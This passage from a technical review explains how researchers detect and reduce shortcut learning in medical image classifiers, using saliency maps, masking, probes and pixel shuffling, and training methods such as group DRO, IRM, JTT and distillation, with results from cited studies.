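A bright area in the right place is much weaker evidence, because different features can occupy the same place. If a network estimates anaemia from the colour of the cheeks, the map will highlight the cheeks whether the colour comes from pallor or from the lamp in the room. The same problem arises in retinal photographs. Doctors look for glaucoma by comparing the optic disc with the cup, a hollow inside it, and the size of the disc alone does not indicate the disease. Sourget and colleagues found that their maps highlighted the disc, as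 hoped. But when they took a network trained on cut-out discs and slightly enlarged the visible area in images with only one of the two diagnoses, its AUROC rose to 1.0, which showed that it was responding to size. Cutting out the disc makes its size unusually easy to detect, so a network trained on whole photographs may rely on size less.

Saliency maps also work poorly for cues that have no location, such as a scanner's noise pattern, and for cues nobody suspects. For *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained networks to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. The maps could reveal the tag and the stripes if the viewer already suspected them and chose a picture that contained them. On pictures without the cue, the maps did not reliably distinguish these networks from normal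 ones. Some maps also highlighted a cue the network was ignoring.

Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. No type of explanation helped people detect the shortcut if the researchers had not told them what to look for. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score explanations and concludes that some may reveal unknown shortcuts.

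Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether saliency maps can at least warn a doctor that a particular prediction is wrong, in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained two networks on the NIH chest X-rays and examined 303,768 decisions per network across NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. For 57.5% of 520 findings at Stanford, the brightest point of the better network's Grad-CAM map fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined. Radiologists who marked a single point hit the area 88.8% of the time.

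For each positive prediction, Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest. They used this number to separate correct predictions from false alarms, and compared it with the network's own confidence, measured as the distance between its score and the threshold. These are the AUROCs for the better network:

| Test site | Concentration of the map | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
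| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Among predictions with equal confidence, those with concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong at NIH but more likely to be correct in Hanoi. As a result, an error detector fitted at NIH performed worse in Hanoi when it used the maps. Adding the maps to a confidence-based detector never raised its AUROC by more than 0.011 for either network at any site.

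Part of the reason is mathematical. Many networks average each feature map over the picture and then compute a weighted sum. If $A_k(p)$ is the strength of feature $k$ at position $p$, $w_k$ is its weight and $N$ is the number of positions, the class activation map (which Grad-CAM generalises) is $M(p)=\sum_k w_kA_k(p)$. Apart from a constant, the score is

$$\sum_k w_k\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_p A_k(p)\right]=\frac{1}{N}\sum_p M(p).$$

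The score is the average of the map, so the map shows the network's decision in another form and can't be used as an independent check on it.

Some maps do not depend much on what the network has learned. *RoentMod* (2025) cites studies in which maps stayed nearly identical after researchers randomised the network's weights. Chapagai and colleagues' Grad-CAM maps passed this randomisation check but still failed to identify errors.

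Combining many saliency maps can reveal more than looking at them one by one. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) averages the saliency in each labelled part of a picture and collects the results in a table. The table exposed reliance on a shortcut that hardly affected accuracy.

### Removing the diseased area

In a masking test, researchers cover the part of the picture that should show signs of the disease. If the network still predicts well, another part of the picture contains information about the target.

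Sourget and colleagues covered the lungs with a black rectangle in chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and trained new networks on what remained. The networks' AUROC was at least 0.85 for effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia. A radiology resident with five years of experience identified only 2 of 35 cases of disease from X-rays with the lungs removed. One of the two was an enlarged heart, which was still visible.

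Networks trained on X-rays with the lungs blacked out show what information is available outside the lungs, but a network trained on whole X-rays might not use it, so Sourget and colleagues also tested networks trained on whole X-rays by giving them masked ones. For all five conditions tested, these networks did better on X-rays with the lungs blacked out than on X-rays showing only the lungs. This comes closer to testing what a network uses, though a large black shape is unlike anything in its training data and can lower accuracy for that reason alone.

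The shape of the mask can also reveal the diagnosis. Fluid at the bottom of the chest (an effusion) hides part of the lung, so a mask that follows the visible lung will be smaller. A rectangular mask removes most of this information, but its height may still differ between ill and healthy people. Signs of disease, such as fluid around the lungs, may extend beyond the mask.

Testing the same networks at another hospital helps separate disease signs from shortcuts. On NIH X-rays, the networks trained on images without lungs had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.63, so most of what they had learned from the Spanish images was useless on the NIH ones. Networks trained on whole X-rays did better but still poorly, with AUROCs from 0.56 to 0.72.

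For glaucoma, masking gave a more reassuring result. Networks trained on whole retinal photographs had an AUROC of 0.68. Those trained on the optic disc alone reached 0.78, and those trained without it reached 0.58 or 0.44, depending on the shape of the mask. These results are consistent with the information coming from the disc, but they don't show whether the networks used the cup or the size of the disc. The erasing test in the Seoul autism study had the same weakness.

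### Changing one cue and keeping the rest

Researchers can also add, remove or swap a single cue. If the output changes while everything else in the picture stays the same, the network uses that cue. This is more direct evidence than a map or a mask, but researchers have to think of the cue first.

Adebayo and colleagues measured a network's reliance on a cue with a spurious score. They took pictures that lacked the cue and that the network did not assign to the class associated with it, then added the cue. The score is the fraction of predictions that switch to that class. Suppose a hospital tag accompanied X-rays of young children in training. If adding the tag to 200 X-rays of older children makes the network classify 180 of them as young, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues treated a network as relying on the cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1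 for every cue and class.

A cue can be harmful even when its spurious score is low, because the score counts only predictions that cross the threshold. In the earlier example, ink beside a mole raised the estimated probability of melanoma from 3.7% to 24%. With a threshold of 50%, no prediction would change and the spurious score would be 0, yet a doctor would probably respond differently to the two estimates. The average change in the odds would show the effect.

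An edit can also change a network's output because it looks artificial. To check for this, DeGrave and colleagues compared their swaps of X-ray markers with 1,000 swaps of random patches. Haugg and colleagues avoided the problem when testing make-up and lighting by using pairs of real photographs of the same person.

Newer methods, such as *RoentMod*, use image generators that edit an X-ray according to a written instruction. The edits look realistic, but a generator learns from data in which the cues already occur together. If you ask it to add a chest drain, it might also make the lung look more collapsed, and you would then attribute the lung's effect on the classifier to the drain. Some methods reduce this risk by letting the user mark which area to change and which to preserve.

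### Scoring the pictures in which cue and target disagree

If the test set records both the diagnosis and the cue, nobody has to edit anything. Suppose a network that detects collapsed lungs gets these results on 1,000 X-rays (the numbers are invented):

| Collapsed lung | Chest drain | X-rays | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 160 | 156 | 97.5% |
| Yes | No | 40 | 8 | 20% |
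| No | No | 760 | 730 | 96% |
| No | Yes | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| All | | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The network's average accuracy is 90%. It detects 82% of collapsed lungs and clears 92% of the other patients, so measuring accuracy separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung doesn't expose the failure either. The failure shows only in the rows where the drain and the diagnosis disagree. These rows contain 8% of the X-rays, including those of every patient whose collapsed lung doctors have not yet treated.

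Groups like these are often small. With 8 correct answers out of 40, the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy runs from about 9% to 36%, which is narrow enough to show a failure here but too wide to compare two similar networks. A low score can also mean that the cases in a group are harder. Small lung collapses without a drain, for example, are harder to detect. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found that performance fell in two large American collections when X-rays with drains were left out, but the remaining cases may also have been harder.

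Calculating AUROC separately for X-rays with and without drains can miss the shortcut. Suppose the appearance of the lung alone gives an AUROC of 0.81, and the network adds the same bonus to the score of every X-ray with a drain. The bonus doesn't change how X-rays with drains rank against each other, or how those without drains do, so both AUROCs are still 0.81. It worsens the ranking only when an ill person without a drain is compared with a healthy person who has one. If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution and the bonus is one standard deviation, the AUROC for these pairs is 0.57.

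### Information that a model holds but does not use

To investigate whether a network uses a patient's age or sex, researchers can freeze its encoder and train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict the attribute from the network's features. Probes often succeed, but this does not show that the network bases its diagnosis on the attribute.

A successful probe shows that an attribute is available to the classifier, which is necessary for a shortcut but not sufficient, because the classifier may not use it. For example, a network might have two features, $z_1$ for pallor and $z_2$ for age, and a classification head that computes $3z_1+0z_2$. A probe can read the patient's age from $z_2$, but the diagnosis does not depend on $z_2$.

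In their work on OSCAR, a method for detecting shortcuts, Achara and colleagues trained one network on X-rays in which the patient's sex matched the diagnosis of effusion 99.5% of the time, and another on balanced data. A probe recovered sex from the two networks almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.924 and 0.909, but the first network's accuracy in its worst group was far lower than the second's. Deleting the feature direction that encoded sex did not change the performance of networks trained on biased data, so unchanged performance after this simple form of erasure does not rule out a shortcut.

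Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, addressed the problem by changing how much a network encodes an attribute. They gave a network for chest X-rays a second head that predicts age from the same features as the diagnosis. In each training step, the shared encoder follows the combined gradient

$$\nabla L_{\text{diagnosis}}+\lambda\,\nabla L_{\text{age}} .$$

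A positive $\lambda$ makes the encoder keep more information about age, and a negative $\lambda$ makes it discard some. The researchers trained 125 networks, using 25 values of $\lambda$ with five random seeds each. For each network, they measured how accurately a new probe could predict age and how much the rates of correct detections and false alarms varied with the patient's age. They called this variation unfairness.

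If a network uses age as a shortcut, unfairness should rise and fall with the amount of age information. If the information merely happens to be there, changing it should make no systematic difference. Brown and colleagues tried this for effusion with the original NIH data and with two altered versions of it. A negative correlation in this table means that networks with larger errors in predicting age were fairer:

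| Training data | Average age gap between ill and healthy | Correlation of age error with unfairness | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.668 | < 0.001 |
| Balanced | Close to zero | 0.116 | 0.218 |

The test therefore gave the right answer in cases where the researchers already knew it. It also confirmed that probes alone are a poor guide to whether a network relies on age. Among networks whose probes had similar errors (8.5 to 9.5 years), performance changed by 1.6% per decade of age after balanced training and by 47% per decade after biased training.

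Among networks that detect enlarged hearts, those that encoded more information about race were also more unfair between Black and white patients (a correlation of 0.469). Some of the 125 networks were fairer than the original and just as accurate. For acne, the test found no significant evidence of a shortcut based on age (a correlation of −0.177, p = 0.075), even though patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than patients with other skin conditions and the network often missed acne in older people. Brown and colleagues suggest other causes for the missed cases, such as acne looking different in older people or there being too few examples. The acne and effusion results differ less than this suggests, because a correlation of −0.224 counted as a shortcut for effusion.

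Brown and colleagues define a shortcut as an effect of a patient attribute, such as age, that makes the network less fair without making it much more accurate. Their test would therefore miss a cue that harms all patients equally, such as a scanner used equally often in every age group. The test also requires that the attribute be recorded for each patient, and it detects whether a shortcut is present but not how strong it is.

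### Comparing three networks

OSCAR compares saliency maps from three networks: the network under test, one trained for the same diagnosis on balanced data, and one trained to predict the attribute, such as sex. The researchers divide the maps into blocks, rank the blocks by importance in each picture, and take each block's median rank over the test set. They then calculate how closely the networks' rankings agree.

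Agreement between the tested network ($T$) and the sex network ($S$) is not enough, because both might use the middle of the chest for good reasons. OSCAR removes whatever agreement the balanced network ($B$) can account for by calculating the partial correlation:

$$\rho_{TS\cdot B}=\frac{\rho_{TS}-\rho_{TB}\,\rho_{SB}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{TB}^2)(1-\rho_{SB}^2)}} .$$

For example, let $\rho_{TB}=0.6$ and $\rho_{SB}=0.5$. If $\rho_{TS}=0.3$, the partial correlation is 0, and the balanced network explains all the agreement between the tested network and the sex network. If $\rho_{TS}=0.8$, the partial correlation is 0.72, which suggests that the tested network uses the same regions as the sex network for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis.

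Achara and colleagues found partial correlations between 0.76 and 0.97 for heavily biased networks on celebrity photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans. As they added more exceptions to the training data, the correlations fell towards zero for X-rays and became negative for celebrities. The method works without anyone having to see the cue, but it requires the attribute's name, aligned pictures and trustworthy saliency maps. Two networks could also use different features in the same region.

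As a check, the researchers reduced the influence of the suspicious regions in a trained network, and its worst-group accuracy on celebrity photographs rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. When they moved the same weights to random places, accuracy averaged 21.1%, so the location mattered. The evidence for X-rays is weaker, since worst-group accuracy rose only from 25.9% to 30.3% in one network and fell slightly in another.

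### Finding the layer where a cue appears

Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024), in *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, looked for shortcuts in the layers of a network instead of the regions of a picture. They used prediction depth, which is roughly the number of layers a picture passes through before the network's internal features indicate its final answer. They combined this with KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to locate the layers where several artificial shortcuts appeared. The depth at which a shortcut appeared correlated with its visual complexity and with how much the network relied on it.

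Boland and colleagues (2025) attached probes to successive layers and recorded each probe's confidence. Noise spread over the whole X-ray made the probes overconfident in the earliest layers, while a small local mark did so only in later ones. The layer where confidence suddenly jumps might therefore indicate what sort of cue to look for.

Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, applied the idea to MedCLIP, a model pretrained on X-rays and medical reports. They froze its image encoder and trained 17 probes to detect collapsed lungs in the NIH collection. The final probe had an AUROC of 0.840 on X-rays with drains and 0.812 on those without, a much smaller gap than Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found in an ordinary network. But this comparison would not reveal whether a probe adds a fixed amount to the score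 of every X-ray with a drain.

The confidence curves provide some evidence of such a bonus. Confidence, the distance of the score from 0.5, stayed low until the thirteenth of the encoder's 16 blocks, then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for collapsed lungs, with or without a drain. For patients without a collapsed lung, it stayed below 0.25 but was higher with a drain than without one. Pedersen and colleagues interpret the late rise as consistent with a local cue like a drain, but one would also expect a late rise if the encoder needs many layers to recognise a collapsed lung.

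The drain labels also limit the test. A network had labelled the X-rays without a collapsed lung, and when the researchers checked five of these, they found drains in three that the network had labelled "no drain". They also compared two makes of scanner in a second collection, from Spain, but the test set included only four collapsed lungs from one of the makes. Because the researchers trained the probes on NIH diagnoses, the probes may have learned to use drains. The test shows how a diagnostic tool built on MedCLIP's features might behave, not how MedCLIP behaves when it matches X-rays to written descriptions.

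### Estimating accuracy elsewhere by shuffling pixels

All these tests except the saliency map and the mask require someone to suspect a particular cue. In *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024) tried to detect shortcuts without suspecting a cue first or using data from another hospital. They randomly shuffled the pixels of each X-ray, which destroys the anatomy but keeps the overall brightness and contrast, and trained a new network on the shuffled images. If this network still predicts the diagnosis, it must be using information other than anatomy. The researchers attribute that information mainly to differences between scanners, settings and departments.

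They estimate the AUROC at another hospital by subtracting this network's advantage over guessing from the ordinary network's AUROC:

$$P_{\text{estimate}}=P_{\text{internal}}-(P_{\text{shuffled}}-0.5).$$

They also shuffled the order of the data in electrocardiograms (ECGs), lung sounds and discharge summaries. Some of their results are:

| Training data | Internal AUROC | Shuffled AUROC | Estimate | AUROC elsewhere |
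|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, Boston | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Chest X-rays, Stanford | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| CT scans, interstitial lung disease | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| ECGs | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

On average, the internal AUROC was 0.20 too high and the estimate 0.04 too low, but errors in opposite directions partly cancel in these averages. With all 11 comparisons weighted equally, the average size of the error was about 0.17 for the internal AUROC and about 0.05 for the estimate. The estimate was closer than the internal AUROC in eight of the 11. It was further off for the Stanford X-rays, which had lost little accuracy elsewhere, and it was 0.18 too low for the ECGs.

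The formula assumes that a network uses every cue that remains after shuffling, and that none of those cues works at another hospital. The researchers checked the second assumption by testing the shuffled networks on shuffled data from other hospitals. The average AUROC was 0.52, barely above chance, so the cues were almost useless there. The first assumption is harder to defend, because a network may not use an available cue if the disease itself is easier to detect.

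Shuffling also misses shortcuts that depend on arrangement, such as which way a patient faces. In photographs of faces or skin, it could also lead researchers to mistake a real sign of disease for a shortcut. Pallor, a sign of anaemia, changes the overall colour of a picture, so it would partly survive the shuffling and the formula would count it as a flaw in the data. Ong Ly and colleagues suggest using a mask instead of shuffling when researchers know where the disease should be. External validation avoids these assumptions, but DeGrave and colleagues warned that data from a second hospital can contain the same shortcut.

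## Training methods meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts

Developers who know or suspect that a network relies on a shortcut can change how they train it. Which methods they can use depends on whether they know the shortcut in each picture, the hospital each picture came from, or only the diagnosis. The methods also address different causes of shortcut learning. In the ward example, the background predicts illness better than pallor does, so the developer has to change what training rewards. If the disease sign is the better cue but the network learns it too slowly under gradient descent, changing how the network learns may be enough.

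### With a label for every shortcut

Rebalancing makes the shortcut useless in the training data. The ward collection has 950 ill people on the ward, 50 ill people elsewhere, 50 healthy people on the ward and 950 healthy people elsewhere. A developer can discard photographs until every group has 50, or include each photograph from the small groups 19 times. Either way, the background matches the diagnosis only half the time, and the best rule uses pallor. Discarding leaves 200 of the 2,000 photographs. Repeating keeps them all, but the network trains on the same 100 exceptions many times and may memorise them.

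Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead changes the quantity that training minimises. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, whereas group DRO looks for the model whose largest group loss is smallest:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $g$ for a group defined by label and shortcut, $n_g$ for the number of pictures in it and $\ell$ for the loss on one picture. In practice, the algorithm gives every group a weight. After each batch, it increases the weights of groups with a high loss, then updates the network on the weighted loss. In the ward example, the worst-group error is 100% for the background rule and 20% for the pallor rule, so the pallor rule is better by this measure.

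When Sagawa and colleagues first applied group DRO to large networks with standard settings, worst-group accuracy rose from 60.0% to 76.9% on Waterbirds but stayed at 41.1% on CelebA. A network that classifies every training picture correctly has almost no loss in any group, so its largest group loss is as close to zero as its average loss. Group DRO made a large difference on both datasets only when the researchers kept the networks from fitting the training pictures perfectly. With a strong penalty on large weights, it reached 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA, whereas ordinary training with the same penalty reached 21.3% and 37.8%. Stopping training early worked about as well as the penalty.

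Even then, accuracy for small groups was lower on new pictures than on training pictures. In the Waterbirds network with the strong penalty, the drop from training to test pictures was 15.4 percentage points for the smallest group and 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore proposed adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training pictures in the group and $C$ is a constant that the developer chooses. With $C=1$, this adds 0.13 for a group of 56 pictures and 0.02 for a group of 3,500, so training gives the small group more weight.

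Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) showed in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that developers may not need to retrain the whole network. They trained a network in the ordinary way, froze its encoder, and fitted a new classification head on a small dataset with equal numbers from every group. This works only if the encoder has learned the disease sign despite the shortcut and the old head gives that sign too little weight.

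### With data from several hospitals

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses differences between hospitals in place of shortcut labels. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), who introduced it in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, require an encoder $\Phi$ whose features allow a single classification head $w$ to be optimal at every hospital simultaneously:

$$w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{for every hospital } e,$$

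where $R_e$ is the average loss at hospital $e$. This condition is hard to enforce directly, so the practical version adds a penalty whenever multiplying all the scores by a constant would lower the loss at one of the hospitals.

Suppose a second hospital photographs patients for the anaemia project, and its backgrounds agree with the diagnosis only 85% of the time. Half of the people photographed at each hospital are ill. A ward background therefore means a 95% probability of illness at the first hospital and 85% at the second, so no single head that uses the background can be optimal at both. Pallor meets the condition because it means an 80% probability of illness at both hospitals, so the same head can be optimal at each.

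Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant risk minimization (IRM) on pictures of coloured digits. Colour matched the label in 80% of pictures in one training set and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test pictures. Shape predicted the label correctly 75% of the time in all three sets. A model trained in the ordinary way classified 17.1% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 66.9% for a model trained with IRM.

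IRM fails if the shortcut is equally reliable at all the training hospitals. If the background agrees with the diagnosis 95% of the time at both hospitals, the background meets IRM's condition as well as pallor does and gives a lower loss, so IRM keeps it. Chest drains may come close to this case because doctors use them everywhere. Adding hospitals helps only if the shortcut's reliability differs among them. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski proved for a linear model that IRM can still select the misleading cues unless there are more training sites than such cues.

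IRM can also reject a genuine disease sign. If 50% of people at one hospital are anaemic but only 10% at the other, a pale person has an 80% probability of anaemia at the first and 31% at the second, even though the disease looks the same at both. Developers would have to correct for the difference in prevalence before applying IRM's condition.

### With only the diagnoses

A network that relies on a shortcut misclassifies pictures where the shortcut fails, so its errors can be used in place of shortcut labels. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) built *Just Train Twice* (JTT) on this idea. They briefly train one network in the ordinary way, then train a second from scratch, giving extra weight to the training pictures the first got wrong.

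In the ward example, a first network that follows the background gets exactly the 100 exceptions wrong. Counting each of them 19 times gives them the same total weight as the other 1,900 photographs, as rebalancing with shortcut labels would have done. But if the first network trains for too long, it memorises the exceptions and makes no errors. If some diagnoses are wrong, those pictures also count as errors and get extra weight when the second network is trained. JTT cannot help with the pooled COVID-19 collections, because they contained no exceptions.

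This table compares each method with ordinary training in the same study:

| Method | Study | Worst group, Waterbirds | Worst group, CelebA | Change in average accuracy (Waterbirds, CelebA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO with early stopping | Sagawa and colleagues | 60.0% → 86.0% | 41.1% → 88.3% | −4.1 and −3.0 points |
| New last layer on balanced data | Kirichenko and colleagues | 74.9% → 92.9% | 46.9% → 88.3% | −3.9 and −4.0 points |
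| JTT | Liu and colleagues | 72.6% → 86.7% | 47.2% → 81.1% | −4.0 and −7.6 points |

JTT needs fewer labels than the other two methods, but Liu and colleagues still used validation pictures with shortcut labels to choose settings such as the extra weight. Li and colleagues instead chose all settings without shortcut labels, using accuracy on pictures from the same source as the training data, and trained every network from random weights. JTT's advantage over ordinary training then largely disappeared. Its worst-group accuracy was 32.9% on Waterbirds, against 32.2% for ordinary training, and 42.1% on CelebA, against 50.5%. At the new hospital in Camelyon17, JTT scored 65.8%, against 78.3%. The random starting weights may explain part of the difference from the original results.

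Li and colleagues also tried balancing only the labels. This raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 50.5% to 68.9%, probably because giving more weight to blond hair also gives more weight to blond men. Balancing the labels made no difference on Waterbirds.

### Comparisons with careful ordinary training

The gains reported in the original papers depend on how well the researchers tuned the competing methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ordinary training with the specialised methods, including IRM and group DRO, on seven datasets in their 2020 paper *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, giving each method the same networks, data and tuning effort. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. They also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, since developers don't have labelled pictures from the place where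 they will use the model.

Later comparisons mostly agreed. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* tested eight methods and found that, on real medical images from several sites, they did not consistently improve on ordinary training. *Change is Hard* compared 20 methods on 12 datasets and found that they helped with some kinds of shift, including spurious correlations, but not with others. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2022), Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues reported that rebalancing did about as well as more complicated methods on benchmarks with a labelled shortcut.

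Salaudeen and colleagues' argument about benchmarks helps reconcile these results. On most of the datasets that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used, models with higher internal accuracy also tend to have higher outside accuracy, so a method that suppresses a shortcut has little to gain. The specialised methods have a large advantage in the worst groups of Waterbirds and CelebA if developers have shortcut labels. The negative results therefore show that a developer who applies these methods without knowing the shortcut should not expect better accuracy at a new hospital, but they don't show that the methods fail to suppress a known shortcut.

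### Separating the diagnosis from the shortcut

Müller and Berens compared rebalancing with feature disentanglement, which tries to keep information about the shortcut out of the features that a network uses for the diagnosis. In most of the versions they tested, the encoder produces two short lists of features, $z_1$ for the diagnosis and $z_2$ for the shortcut. Training minimises

$$L_{\text{classification}}+\lambda\,D(z_1,z_2),$$

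where $D$ measures how strongly the two lists depend on each other. One such measure, distance correlation, is high if pictures with similar values of $z_1$ also tend to have similar values of $z_2$. Another, mutual information, requires training an additional network to estimate it. Adversarial training uses a single list and changes the encoder so that a second head can't predict the shortcut from it.

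For one task, they used chest X-rays in which the patient's sex matched the diagnosis of effusion 95% of the time. For another, they used cross-sectional scans of the retina, and the network had to detect drusen, which are deposits under the retina. Here the shortcut was an artificial filter that removed some of the fine detail. They then tested the networks on pictures in which the correlation was reversed:

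| Method | AUROC, chest X-rays | AUROC, retinal scans | Accuracy of predicting sex from the diagnosis features | Training time, chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% | 6 minutes |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% | 2 minutes |
| Adversarial training | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% | 19 minutes |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% | 14 minutes |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% | 3 minutes |
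| Mutual information | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% | 52 minutes |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.49 | 0.82 | 82% | 5 minutes |

On the chest X-rays, rebalancing alone did practically as well as the best methods. The difference of 0.01 was much smaller than the standard deviation between training runs, which was 0.03 to 0.05. On the retinal scans, adding distance correlation to rebalancing raised the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.98, though the results for rebalancing alone varied widely.

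Disentanglement had a clearer effect on what the features contained. After rebalancing, a simple classifier could still predict sex from the diagnosis features with 67% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. As in Brown and colleagues' tests, this doesn't mean the network used sex to make the diagnosis.

Maximum mean discrepancy did poorly, and Müller and Berens suggest it may be too sensitive to how the features are distributed. A simpler reason may be that their formula compares the overall distributions of $z_1$ and $z_2$, so identical $z_1$ and $z_2$ would count as perfectly separated even though each can be predicted exactly from the other.

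The methods helped less when the correlation was weaker. On a third dataset, handwritten digits with line thickness as the shortcut, none gave a substantial gain until the correlation exceeded 85%. On the retinal scans, improvements appeared at around 90%, and on the chest X-rays some methods already helped between 70% and 85%. A developer whose data contain a mild shortcut may therefore gain little, while one who pools data from separate sources may gain a lot, as long as the data include some exceptions to the correlation.

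### Learning from a teacher trained on clean pictures

A developer who cannot afford to label the shortcut in every picture may still be able to assemble a small collection without it. Boland and colleagues trained a "teacher" network on 20% of their data, which was free of the shortcut, and a "student" network on the other 80%, which contained it. They attached probes to several layers of both networks and trained the student to match the teacher's predicted probabilities at these layers, in addition to minimizing the usual loss on the diagnoses. This technique is called knowledge distillation. Matching at several layers matters for shortcuts such as noise, which already affect the earliest layers.

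The researchers added artificial shortcuts, either faint noise over the whole picture or a small square, to chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. They then compared the share of ill patients the network detected when the shortcut pointed to the right diagnosis and when it pointed to the wrong one. For skin lesions, with a square in a fixed place that matched the diagnosis 95% of the time, the gap was 86 percentage points for ordinary training, 80 for group DRO, 79 for JTT and 10 for the student. The student was less effective against noise on the chest X-rays, where its gap was 37 points, compared with 94 for ordinary training.

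Boland and colleagues also trained networks with noise that matched the diagnosis perfectly, then tested them on X-rays from another hospital. The student had an AUROC of 0.733, against 0.461 for ordinary training and 0.737 for a network trained without the noise. When the student was trained to match only the teacher's final output, it relied on the shortcut much more. A teacher trained on general photographs usually helped less than one trained on the medical task.

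The comparison favours the student, because its teacher used clean pictures that the other methods apparently did not use. The researchers also ran group DRO and JTT with the recommended settings without tuning them for these data, although both methods are sensitive to their settings. The researchers could make clean pictures by not adding the shortcut, but a hospital would have to find them, which requires knowing what to exclude.

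Standard ways of altering training pictures helped only with some shortcuts. CutMix replaces a patch of one picture with a patch from another. On chest X-rays where a randomly placed square always matched the diagnosis, CutMix reduced the detection gap from 99 points to 13. When the shortcut was noise, the gap stayed at 99 points because every patch contains the noise.

Pretraining can also direct a network towards the disease. Bai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Classification*, compared pretraining on outlined lesions, on pictures paired with text, and on relationships between pictures. They report that all three drew the network's attention towards lesions and that pairing pictures with text worked best. As with saliency maps, though, attention to lesions is only weak evidence that the network relies on them for its predictions.

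### Letting a language model propose the shortcuts

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, penalise a network for using a cue even if the cue matches every training label. They first find the direction in which the network's features change when the cue changes. If $z$ is the list of features, $s(z)$ the score and $v$ the direction, they add

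$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[(\nabla s(z)\cdot v)^2\right]$$

to the loss. For a score of $3z_{\text{pallor}}+2z_{\text{background}}$, moving along the background direction changes the score at a rate of 2, so the penalty is $4\lambda$. The network can avoid it by reducing that weight to zero, and it may still recognise the background.

They tested this on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. They calculated the direction from 64 other birds, each shown on both backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy rose from 51.6% with ordinary training to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the form of the penalty. When they kept the direction fixed, the network began to represent the background along a different direction, which the penalty did not affect, so they recalculated the direction during training.

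For chest X-rays, they used a language model to look for the shortcut. The 1,152 training X-rays showed either a collapsed lung with a drain or neither. The method had these steps:

1. A pretrained network converted the X-rays into features, and a second network, a sparse autoencoder, broke these down into 12,288 simpler features.
2. The researchers kept the 120 that best separated the X-rays with a collapsed lung from those without.
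3. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, described what each feature responded to and scored from 0 to 10 how likely it was to be a misleading cue.
4. The researchers used the features with scores of at least 8 to sort X-rays by how strongly they showed such cues, and calculated the directions to penalise from the differences.

The language model identified features for drains, but also for electrode leads, printed text and the edges of the image. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on data in which drains and collapsed lungs were unrelated. Several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded 56.0%.

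With only 25 test patients in each group, the 95% confidence interval around 56% runs from about 37% to 73%, so the test can't show that the penalty works better than balanced data. An accuracy of 56% in the worst group would also be far too low for hospital use. The method still depended on labels for drains, which Fel and colleagues used to choose the settings and to assemble the balanced set of 600 X-rays from which they calculated the directions, though not in the calculation itself. The experiment suggests that a language model can help name shortcuts, but it doesn't yet suggest that the model can replace the people who label them.

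### Generative classifiers

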